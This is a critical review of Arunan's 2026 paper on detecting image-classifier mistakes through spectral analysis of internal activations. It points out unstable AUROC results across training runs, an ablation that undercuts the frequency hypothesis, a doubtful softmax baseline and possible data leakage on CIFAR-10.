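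### A spectral detector with unstable results

In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) trained a detector on ordinary mistakes, shifted or noisy pictures, and attacked pictures, but tested it only on ordinary CIFAR-10 mistakes. The results therefore don't show how well it detects attacks, whether or not the attacker knows about the detector.

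The detector reads a classifier's internal numbers at five points and treats them as signals, like sound recordings. It measures their frequencies, their variation at different scales, and simple statistics such as their average and spread. Arunan hypothesizes that the frequencies change more from layer to layer when the classifier is about to make a mistake.

The average change was only slightly larger for wrong answers (6.99) than for right ones (6.86), with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups. If the values followed bell curves, this difference alone would give an AUROC of about 0.54. The difference was statistically significant because the test used 10,000 pictures, but it is of little use for judging a single answer.

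The complete detector had an average AUROC of 0.790, with a standard deviation of 0.253, over three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The runs scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so the second was no better than guessing. When Arunan removed the part that measures frequencies, the AUROC of the first run rose from 0.909 to 0.958. Arunan warns that the two versions trained for different lengths of time, but the result does not support the idea that the detector works because it measures frequencies.

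The comparison with older methods is also doubtful. Arunan reports an AUROC of 0.505 for the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, which is barely better than chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel had measured 0.93, and Jaeger and colleagues 0.937. The classifiers differ, but such a large gap suggests a problem with the test or with the classifier's confidence values. If the maximum softmax probability had scored about 0.93 here too, the detector's average of 0.790 would be well below it.

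Arunan also took training examples from the CIFAR-10 validation set and tested the detector on mistakes from the same set. The detector may therefore have memorised some of the images, which would inflate its score. In preliminary tests with a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, the detector's AUROC was 0.519.
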